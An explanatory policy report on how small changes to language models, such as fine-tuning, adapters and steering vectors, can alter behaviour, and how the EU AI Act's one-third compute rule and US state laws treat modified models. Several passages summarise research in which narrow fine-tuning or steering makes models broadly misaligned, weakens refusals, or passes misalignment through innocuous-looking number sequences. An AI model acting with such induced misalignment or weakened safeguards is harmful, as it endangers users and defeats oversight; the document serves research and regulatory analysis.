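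The control experiments suggest that the size of a change does not by itself predict its effect. Betley and colleagues trained one version of the model on the same insecure code, but in each example the user asked for it, say for a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned, even though the amount of training was about the same. They think the assistant's apparent intent in the examples makes the difference.

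Very small adapters can produce the same effect. Betley and colleagues cite work that found it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest that ordinary LoRA allows. The effect also occurs in a model the size of the one in the running example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate and partly restored its general alignment.

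Changing only a model's activations can be enough to make it give misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared how a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters processes the same text when told that the speaker is reckless and when told that the speaker is careful. He then added the difference to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning it. As he increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect, so the result depended on the direction of the change, not just its size.

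Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found much the same on a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They derived a steering vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on insecure code. Applying it to the original model produced more harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. On average the steered model was more harmful than the fine-tuned copy, and its harmful answers were more coherent, with less stray programming material. A regulator that treated steering as configuration rather than modification would have let through the more harmful of the two versions.

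There are good reasons not to treat emergent misalignment as a regular consequence of fine-tuning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter. Training on about 40 examples of good financial advice removed most of the misbehaviour, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and after they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The apparent cure had depended on answer length, and they argue that researchers need to control for such superficial features before relying on these results.

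Nadaf also failed to reproduce the most important control. In his fine-tuning runs, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The model trained on the same code presented as educational gave them, if anything, more often, at 4.5% to 8.0%. His model is much smaller than GPT-4o and the rates are low, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect of intent varies from model to model.

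A few bad examples in the training data may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. Betley and colleagues cite another team's finding that the model became broadly misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. A small amount of later training on harmless examples also reduced the problem, even when those examples came from a different field. Under those conditions, a handful of bad answers among a firm's customer letters would probably not have made its model broadly misaligned.

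Fine-tuning could go wrong in ways that reading the data would not reveal. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model can pass the misalignment on. The sequences looked harmless, and the researchers had removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Firms now commonly fine-tune on text from other AI models, so they may need to know how those models behave.

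### Accidental damage to safeguards

Broad misalignment and the loss of safeguards are separate problems. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so, but did not become hostile in ordinary conversation. A test that contains only harmful requests could therefore miss broad misalignment. On one such test, StrongREJECT, Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of a problem in a model that gave harmful answers to innocent questions. However, Cao and colleagues found more harmful answers on the same test after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the two problems can also occur together.

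Modifiers can weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Williams and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, list such damage as one of the main ways downstream modifiers can increase risk. Glass and colleagues saw the opposite effect in the experiment described earlier, where ordinary fine-tuning on examples that included a few refusals restored much of the refusing they had suppressed. Whether ordinary training weakens or strengthens a safeguard seems to depend on the starting model and on what the examples contain, and nobody could have predicted the direction from the amount of training.

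Steering for harmless purposes carries a similar risk. Cao and colleagues describe tests in which other researchers used steering vectors to make a model less likely to refuse innocent requests, or to make it answer in a fixed data format. In both cases, attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded more often. Another team found that even random vectors could weaken refusals. The firm in the example wants a more cautious tone, which sounds safer than either of these aims, but it would have to test the steered model's refusals to be sure.

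### When steering does little

Steering does not always have such strong effects. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the effects varied greatly with the model and its size, and were strongest in the middle and later layers. A stronger vector made the model more harmful up to a point, beyond which its text became incoherent. The measured rate of harmful answers then fell, because the researchers counted only coherent ones. Two firms could therefore add vectors of equal length to the same model, and one could get a dangerous assistant while the other got incoherent text.

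Earlier studies also disagreed about whether steering a model on one topic affects its behaviour on others. Cao and colleagues cite one team that found little spread between topics and another whose vector, meant only to produce insecure code, led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute the disagreement to differences in how the teams built and tested their vectors. That is plausible, since their own results depend so much on such choices, but this dependence also means that nobody can yet say what a typical steering vector does.

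A plain prompt can also work better than an attempt to store its effect in the weights. This happened on some of the tasks that Mazzawi and colleagues tried, and when Skianis and Likas reworded their questions.

Editing the weights can also leave a behaviour almost untouched. Nadaf tried to remove emergent misalignment from fine-tuned models with three edits, and it persisted each time. Suppressing the relevant pattern in the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model failed to learn the narrow task as well. Nadaf tested a single model, so others may respond differently.

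### Training compute as a measure of effect

A change that is tiny in parameter count can be moderate in compute. Vakada and colleagues used under five GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) to train their bias terms and about 80 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning involved 76,000 times as many parameters but only 16 to 18.5 times as much processor time, because both methods run the whole model on every attempt. Both jobs were very small next to the original training of a large model. At the same speed, the 4,096 processors that Hernández-Cano and colleagues used for Apertus could do the first job in about four seconds and the second in little more than a minute.

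One way to judge whether such small amounts matter is to ask how much extra original training would have produced the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 60% on a test, and a technique that takes little compute raises its score to 70%. If a model without the technique would need 5C of training compute to reach 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

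Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute a model would need to match the gains from a range of techniques. For most techniques, it would need more than five times as much to match the gain on the relevant test, and for some more than 20 times. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This took about 0.1% of the original training compute, and on some tests Toolformer beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute as Toolformer.

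These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and they were always rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also depend heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later paper, concluded that there was too little data to project the gains forward and listed problems with the measure itself.

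Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's first such model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. On a test of advanced science questions, o1 improved on GPT-4o by about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 as a central figure, though developers probably did less than 20% more training. In the Claude models, about half the gain came from letting the model write longer answers, which requires no extra training. Roughly one test in ten showed no improvement. Epoch AI describes the estimates as highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models were related.

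Prompts show even more clearly that a change can have a large effect while using little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on one set of language tests, putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Prompting involves no training, so any threshold for training compute would count it as zero.

Compute is a much better guide to what the original model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best performance that models built with a given amount of compute have reached after further training. That upper limit rises steadily with the compute used in the original training, while the scores of models before any further training follow this pattern less closely. The original developer's compute therefore gives a rough idea of how far later modifiers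 can take a model, but a modifier's own compute is a poor guide to how close a particular change has brought the model to that limit.

High spending on further training is still informative, because firms seldom pay for a long training run unless they expect it to do something, and within one method more parameters usually help, as the results of Morris and colleagues show. Low spending is harder to interpret. The example firm's 100 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the original 15 trillion, but they amount to several hundred books. That could cover one specialised field in depth, though it is too little to teach the model most subjects from scratch. The 6,000 examples that changed GPT-4o's behaviour would have been a small order for any company that sells fine-tuning.

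The published experiments do not show how often small changes have large effects in practice. Most use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, especially Qwen models, and researchers tend to publish the changes that had remarkable effects. Nobody has measured the effects of a representative sample of the adapters and steering vectors that ordinary firms use. Most might well do only what their makers intended. Until someone takes such a sample, a low count of parameters or operations is reasonable evidence that a modifier has not added a broad range of new knowledge, but poor evidence that the model still refuses the requests it used to refuse.

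## The European Union's one-third compute rule

The European Union relies mainly on compute to decide when a downstream modifier takes on a developer's duties, although the amount of compute a modifier uses is a poor guide to how much it has changed a model's behaviour. The European Commission set out the test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

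The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the AI Act and intends to enforce it. The guidelines are not law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and the market change. The official download page still offers the July 2025 text.

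### How a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission holds that most changes to a model should not make anyone its provider. It cites the Blue Guide, the Union's handbook on product rules, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. Similarly, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

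It is hard to judge whether a modification is significant, so the Commission adds what it calls an indicative criterion. A modifier normally counts as the provider if the modification used more than one-third as much training compute as the original model.

Some upstream developers do not publish how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP. The Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, and the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from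 text.

These substitutes create an odd jump in the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier that cannot find out the compute behind a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may use about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP before it becomes a provider. If the model had taken slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be a hundred times higher, although the model would be more capable and its provider would have heavier duties. For nearly all general-purpose models, the substitute is also no higher than the ordinary limit, so a modifier gains nothing by not finding out the original model's compute.

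### The duties that follow

A firm that crosses the threshold usually has fewer obligations than the upstream developer. It must document its modification, including any new training data, for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but only for the data it used itself. A firm based outside the Union must appoint a representative there. If the firm publishes the modified weights free of charge under a free and open-source licence, it can avoid the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

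The duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models, including notifying the Commission within two weeks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the upstream developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Its online answers to common questions don't mention this heavier case, and describe the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the changes and the new data.

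Developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has explained what this means for a firm that substantially modifies such a model in the meantime. The firm might have to add to documentation that does not yet exist.

### Why the original developer never makes a new model

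The one-third rule does not apply to the upstream developer. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission explains that developers may use techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging repeatedly, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

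The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have treated a developer's own later changes as producing a distinct model once they took more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The final text drops this rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that later development by the original provider is now "never a new model".

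The same training can therefore have different legal consequences depending on who does it. Suppose the customer-service firm and the upstream developer each train the example model on another six trillion tokens. The firm becomes the provider of a new model, while the developer's model still counts as the same one and the developer must update its documentation. This difference is reasonable if the aim is to make someone responsible for every model, because the developer is already responsible for its own. The rule is less helpful to a customer who wants to know whether this month's model is the one they tested last month.

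When a customer fine-tunes a model on a host's computers, it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Working out the numbers

The European Commission lets firms estimate training compute in any way that they believe is accurate to within 30%, and describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of processors by the running time, the processors' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. For ordinary large language models there is a simpler formula,

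C ≈ 6PD,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the steps of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For the example model, with its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the original training compute is

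6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the firm would have to fine-tune the model on more than five trillion tokens to become a provider. Its adapter uses 100 million tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. This figure is an upper limit, because the software doesn't have to calculate adjustments for the weights that stay fixed. However, the firm can't use the adapter's 21 million parameters as P, since every training token still passes through the whole model.

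The Commission's examples assume that Nvidia's H100 processor runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one processor could do the adapter's share of the arithmetic in about a day but would need about 135 years to reach the threshold.

The table shows the same calculation for all six changes, on the assumption that the firm derives its steering vector from 500,000 tokens of example answers and uses the same 100 million tokens for both the adapter and full fine-tuning.

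| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 | None |
| Document retrieval | 0 | None |
| Steering vector | 0 | None |
| Bias edit | 0, or 7 × 10¹⁶ if finding the vector counts | At most one part in 30 million |
| LoRA adapter | At most 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | At most one part in 50,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | One part in 50,000 |

None of the six changes comes close to the one-third threshold. The test also barely distinguishes the adapter from full fine-tuning, because both run the whole model on the same text.

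The draft was far stricter. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft would have presumed that a modifier was a provider once the modifier had used more than a third of 10²² FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For the example model, that is about 8 billion tokens, which a company could have exceeded by continuing the model's training on a large collection of legal or medical texts. The final threshold is 630 times higher, at about five trillion tokens, and very few companies other than model developers would train on that many.

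### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's guidelines define the compute to be counted in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To determine whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

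The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate private training data with a model, even if the developer later discards some of that data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, experiments whose only result was knowledge for its staff, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

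These definitions work well for ordinary fine-tuning but are harder to apply to techniques that change a model without training it, or that spread the training among several organisations.

**Steering stored in a bias term.** A steering vector that software adds while the model runs updates no parameters, so its training compute is zero. If the firm writes the same vector into a bias term, it changes up to 8,192 parameters, and the compute used to find the vector arguably contributes directly to an update. Counting that compute makes no practical difference, as the table shows. The compute test therefore treats two changes with the same effect alike, whereas a test based on altered weights would treat them differently. But the compute test ignores both changes, even when the steering vector is like the one that Cao and colleagues found made a model more harmful than fine-tuning did.

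Suppose two other companies have each fine-tuned the example model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the customer-service firm merges their versions. Merging takes almost no compute, but the European Commission's cumulative count includes the compute used to train any weights a developer combines. If the one-third rule works the same way, the merged modifications total 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the firm becomes a provider without having trained anything. If only the firm's own compute counts, it does not become a provider. This second reading seems closer to the text for this model, because the sentence on merging concerns cumulative compute. The Commission gives no example of a modifier that merges models.

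The guidelines have no rule for successive companies that each modify a model using less than a third of its original training compute. Suppose one company trains the example model further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another then adds the same amount. Neither crosses the threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴, but the total is now 10.3 × 10²⁴, which is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the indicative criterion, nobody is the provider of the resulting model, since the upstream developer is the provider only of the original.

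It is also unclear which model the second company should treat as the original. If it uses the first company's version, its allowance rises to almost 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that reading, three companies in succession could each add 30% to the compute used so far and together more than double it.

The April draft partly addressed this with a rule that Hacker and Holweg describe. A modifier would also have become a provider of a systemic-risk model if its work brought the combined compute of the original and the modification above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing the work. The Commission left it out of the final version of the section on modifiers, but it could still respond to deliberate splitting, since the Act treats a company that has a model developed for it as the provider.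 That would not cover unrelated companies that happen to build on one another's work.

A single firm that keeps making small changes is less of a concern, at least at the scale of the example. If the firm trained a new adapter every month and all the compute counted together, it would take more than 4,000 years to reach the threshold.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If the student starts from random weights, it is a new model and the one-third rule does not apply. If the developer starts from an existing small model, it is modifying that model and the rule applies. In both cases, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even though the student's new abilities come from that model.

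Under the cumulative count, a developer that trains a model on text written by another model has to include the compute used to write the text if it keeps the text private, but not if the text is publicly accessible. Suppose the example model writes 10 billion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on it takes about 4.8 × 10²⁰, roughly a third as much. Two students with identical weights could therefore have different totals, depending on whether the text was public. Hacker and Holweg argue instead that a model distilled from one above the compute threshold for general-purpose models should count as equally general unless there is evidence that it isn't.

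A modifier can improve a model's answers while it runs by letting it reason for longer or by taking the majority answer from several attempts. Neither method involves training, so the compute they use doesn't count toward the one-third threshold. Software that keeps updating a model's parameters during use is harder to classify. Its compute contributes directly to parameter updates, but the Act's preamble defines cumulative compute in terms of methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment".

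Reinforcement learning raises a similar question before deployment, because the model generates many attempts during training. Under the cumulative count, a developer would probably have to include the compute used to generate them, since the attempts are private training data. For an ordinary model, it is debatable whether that compute contributes "directly". The guidelines also have no rule for the experiment by Skianis and Likas, in which large AI models wrote changes into a small model's weights without training it.

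These ambiguities matter little to the firm in the example, which is far below the threshold on any reading. But a well-funded company that wanted to make a big change and avoid the duties could exploit them by choosing the techniques that count least toward the threshold.

### The Commission's reasons for using compute

The European Commission's main argument is legal certainty, since a firm can estimate its compute before it starts, without running any tests. In its April draft, the Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities but "currently the best metric for legal certainty", and it considered benchmarks too immature to use. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson called the compute criterion fairly straightforward for companies to check. These remarks all concern the related question of when a model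 is general-purpose. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

The argument is strong for a firm like the one in the example. Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, and an error of 30% does not matter to a firm 50,000 times below the limit. But Endal and colleagues, who run companies or advise them on compliance, warn that modifiers may struggle to estimate compute reliably when the upstream developer has not given them the information they need.

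The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly for proportionality. The same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model, so companies that modify large models would reach a fixed limit sooner. The relative rule avoids this. If the modifier trains the whole model, P in the formula is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out, and the modifier exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

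The one-third rule treats models of different sizes equally, but not models with different amounts of training data. The Commission's annex lists a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and one with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could train the smaller model on almost 12 trillion new tokens before becoming a provider, but the larger one on only 4 trillion.

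The Commission also expects a modifier above the threshold to have used a lot of data, which would justify requiring a copyright policy and a summary of training content. That is usually right, but a modifier can also reach the threshold by training repeatedly on a smaller dataset, because the formula counts every pass over the same text. One model in the annex reached about 10 trillion training tokens by going over 61 billion tokens 164 times.

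The European Commission describes the rule as forward-looking. It acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion now, but expects more to do so as companies spend more compute on modifying models. In its online answers, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### The case for looking at capabilities and risks

Critics object that a compute threshold misses the changes that matter most for safety. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples. Even if each were 1,000 tokens long, training the example model on this data would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/800,000 of the threshold.

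Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. They adapt it from methods engineers use to find possible product failures. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the review found major new risks. They base this on an analogy with the Act's rules on substantial modification of high-risk AI systems. For general duties such as documentation, a significant change in any risk relevant to the Act would be enough. The heavier safety duties would apply only if the change affected systemic risk.

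Under their test, the same technique can have different legal consequences. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would not make a firm a provider, but retrieval from the files of a nuclear regulator might. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be an insubstantial modification, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The customer-service firm would probably pass, since it wants to use its own manuals and correspondence. It would need to check the correspondence for problems such as accusations against named people, which the model might repeat.

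The proposal would catch many dangerous changes that the Commission's threshold ignores, but it would lose much of the threshold's certainty. Two careful firms could review the same data and disagree about whether a risk was major. A review on paper would also miss unexpected effects. A reviewer might object to insecure code, but not to the harmless-looking number sequences that passed on misalignment in the experiment described earlier. Finding such effects requires testing the modified model, and Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that many downstream firms lack the capacity for comprehensive evaluations.

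If a maintenance assistant gives dangerous advice because it retrieves out-of-date manuals, the fault lies in the system rather than the model. Hacker and Holweg accept this and would leave most such cases to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, with an exception for catastrophic risks. Even for those risks, it seems strange to call a firm the provider of a new model when the model has not changed.

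The guidelines may already contain a version of what the critics want, because the underlying question is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and one-third as a rule of thumb. On this reading, a firm that used a little compute to remove the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could be its provider, because it had significantly changed that risk.

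The European Commission has not clearly said whether its one-third rule allows exceptions. It expressly allows them in both directions for its 10²³ FLOP criterion, so a model below that figure can still be general-purpose, but the passage on the one-third rule includes no such statement. The Commission's online answers suggest that there are no exceptions below the threshold, because they describe the exceptional circumstances in which the rule applies as "specifically" those where a modifier uses more than a third of the original compute. A firm that is fairly sure its compute is below the threshold therefore still cannot be sure of its legal position.

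Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, using prompts and retrieval. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model, but decided to keep technical documentation as a precaution. They suggest that others who modify models either record every adaptation in case a provider's duties apply, or assume that the duties apply only if the change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or crosses the compute threshold. They warn that a firm that takes the second approach may need stronger arguments if a regulator challenges it.

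Keeping records takes little work, and it is probably enough for a firm like the one in the example. The case for a capability or risk test is much stronger when the original model is dangerous, because the Commission's approach can leave no one required to reassess a modified version. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its training compute, but this does not determine who counts as the provider of a modified version.

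### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, which could help companies that cannot get information from their model's developer.

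Attention then turned to safety incidents at the largest laboratories. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them as the first test of the rules. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the Union was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

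None of these reported actions has tested the one-third rule. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an undated summary of the AI Office's answers to companies, says the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, so disputes may not become public. It also says that responsibility for a modified model can depend on the degree of modification and on who has operational control, which sounds more flexible than a fixed fraction of compute.

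The rule also depends on modifiers' own calculations. A firm that concludes it is below the threshold does not have to tell the AI Office, so the office may never learn that the modified model exists. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups asked the Union to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their use of compute. The groups were concerned with the developers of the most advanced models, whose data centres are easy to find. Checking a modifier's figure would be harder, because the finished weights do not show how much compute went into them.

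## Fine-tuning and derivative models in United States and Chinese rules

American lawmakers also rely on training compute, but they set fixed amounts, while the European Commission uses a fraction. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The example model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ to train, about a sixteenth of that, so none of the firm's six changes would bring it under the American rules on frontier (most capable) models.

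To test the definitions, suppose the firm starts instead from a larger open-weight model, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. By the formula 6PD, the original training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and full fine-tuning on the firm's 100 million tokens would add 3 × 10²⁰. The fine-tuning would take about 170 processor-hours, or $340, on H100 processors running at half their peak speed and rented at an assumed $2 an hour.

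### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's definitions of modified models are much more detailed than those in the laws that followed.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For the larger model, that much fine-tuning would mean training on 10 trillion tokens. Whoever did it would have become a developer, who had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and undergo yearly outside audits, among other duties. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures.

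A copy that fell short of those limits could still be a "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The term "derivative" mainly determined how far the original developer's duties extended, though it seems an odd word for the unmodified copies it included. Making a derivative did not turn a firm into a developer. The original developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. This requirement led to a fight over the bill's effect on open-weight models.

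Steering fits the bill's definition of a post-training modification fairly well. The bill defined the term as "modifying the capabilities" of a model "by any means", and its examples included giving the model access to tools or data and removing its safeguards. Removing safeguards mostly changes what a model will do, so the legislature seems to have used "capabilities" loosely enough to include a more cautious tone, which is hardly a new capability in the ordinary sense. Whether steering meets this definition does not affect whether the steered model is a derivative, because the firm has combined its copy with steering software.

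The bias edit is harder to classify. The California Legislature defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". The firm edited the bias term directly, without training, but it found the values by running the model on example answers. The copy is a derivative if the edit doesn't count as fine-tuning. If it does, the copy seems to fall outside the definition of a derivative, because the work cost far less than $10 million.

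The same gap excludes the $340 full fine-tune, even though the list includes unmodified copies. The gap looks like a drafting error. A court could have closed it by treating any working chatbot as a copy "combined with other software", but then the $10 million limit would have had almost no effect.

Whether a copy with an adapter counts as a derivative could depend on whether the adapter has been merged into the model. While the adapter stays in its own file, the covered model's weights are unchanged, so a strict reader would say that no fine-tuning has taken place and that the copy is a derivative for one of the other reasons. Merging the adapter changes the weights, and the copy may then no longer count as a derivative, even though it behaves exactly as before.

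These gaps would probably have mattered less in practice because the original developer's safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning regardless of its cost.

### Whether a small fine-tune makes a frontier developer

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no category for derivative models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as SB 53's stricter predecessor.

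The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this total as cumulative compute.

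If computing power is counted cumulatively, the firm's fine-tuned copy of the larger model is a frontier model, since its total is slightly above 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But the firm has duties only if it is a frontier developer, which the law defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The firm used 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/330,000 of the required amount. To qualify as a frontier developer, it would have to train the larger model on 33 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the original developer used.

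The reading that counts only the firm's own compute is much stronger. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the rule on counting compute, which includes the original training run, so one could argue that the firm's total starts at 1.2 × 10²⁶. But this would make the requirement that the person has used the computing power almost meaningless, and anyone could become a frontier developer for $340. The California Legislature also stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

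Under that reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The European guidelines have a similar gap for companies that build on one another's work.

SB 53 is stricter about changes that a frontier developer makes to its own model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and must explain them in a published safety framework.

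The phrase does not refer to weights. If a frontier developer released a steered version of its model that refused far fewer dangerous requests, it could hardly call the change insubstantial just because the weights were the same. Routine quantisation changes the weights, but it probably would not require a new report if tests showed the same behaviour.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. An intruder who steered a hosted model without changing its weights could cause the same harm, but the developer would have to report it under another part of the definition, such as unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control of the model.

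Another California law is more likely than SB 53 to affect the customer-service firm, which fine-tunes a small model on its own correspondence. According to the official digest at the start of SB 53, that law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data when they make a generative AI system, or "a substantial modification" to one, available to Californians. The digest mentions no minimum amount of compute.

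### New York and distillation

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

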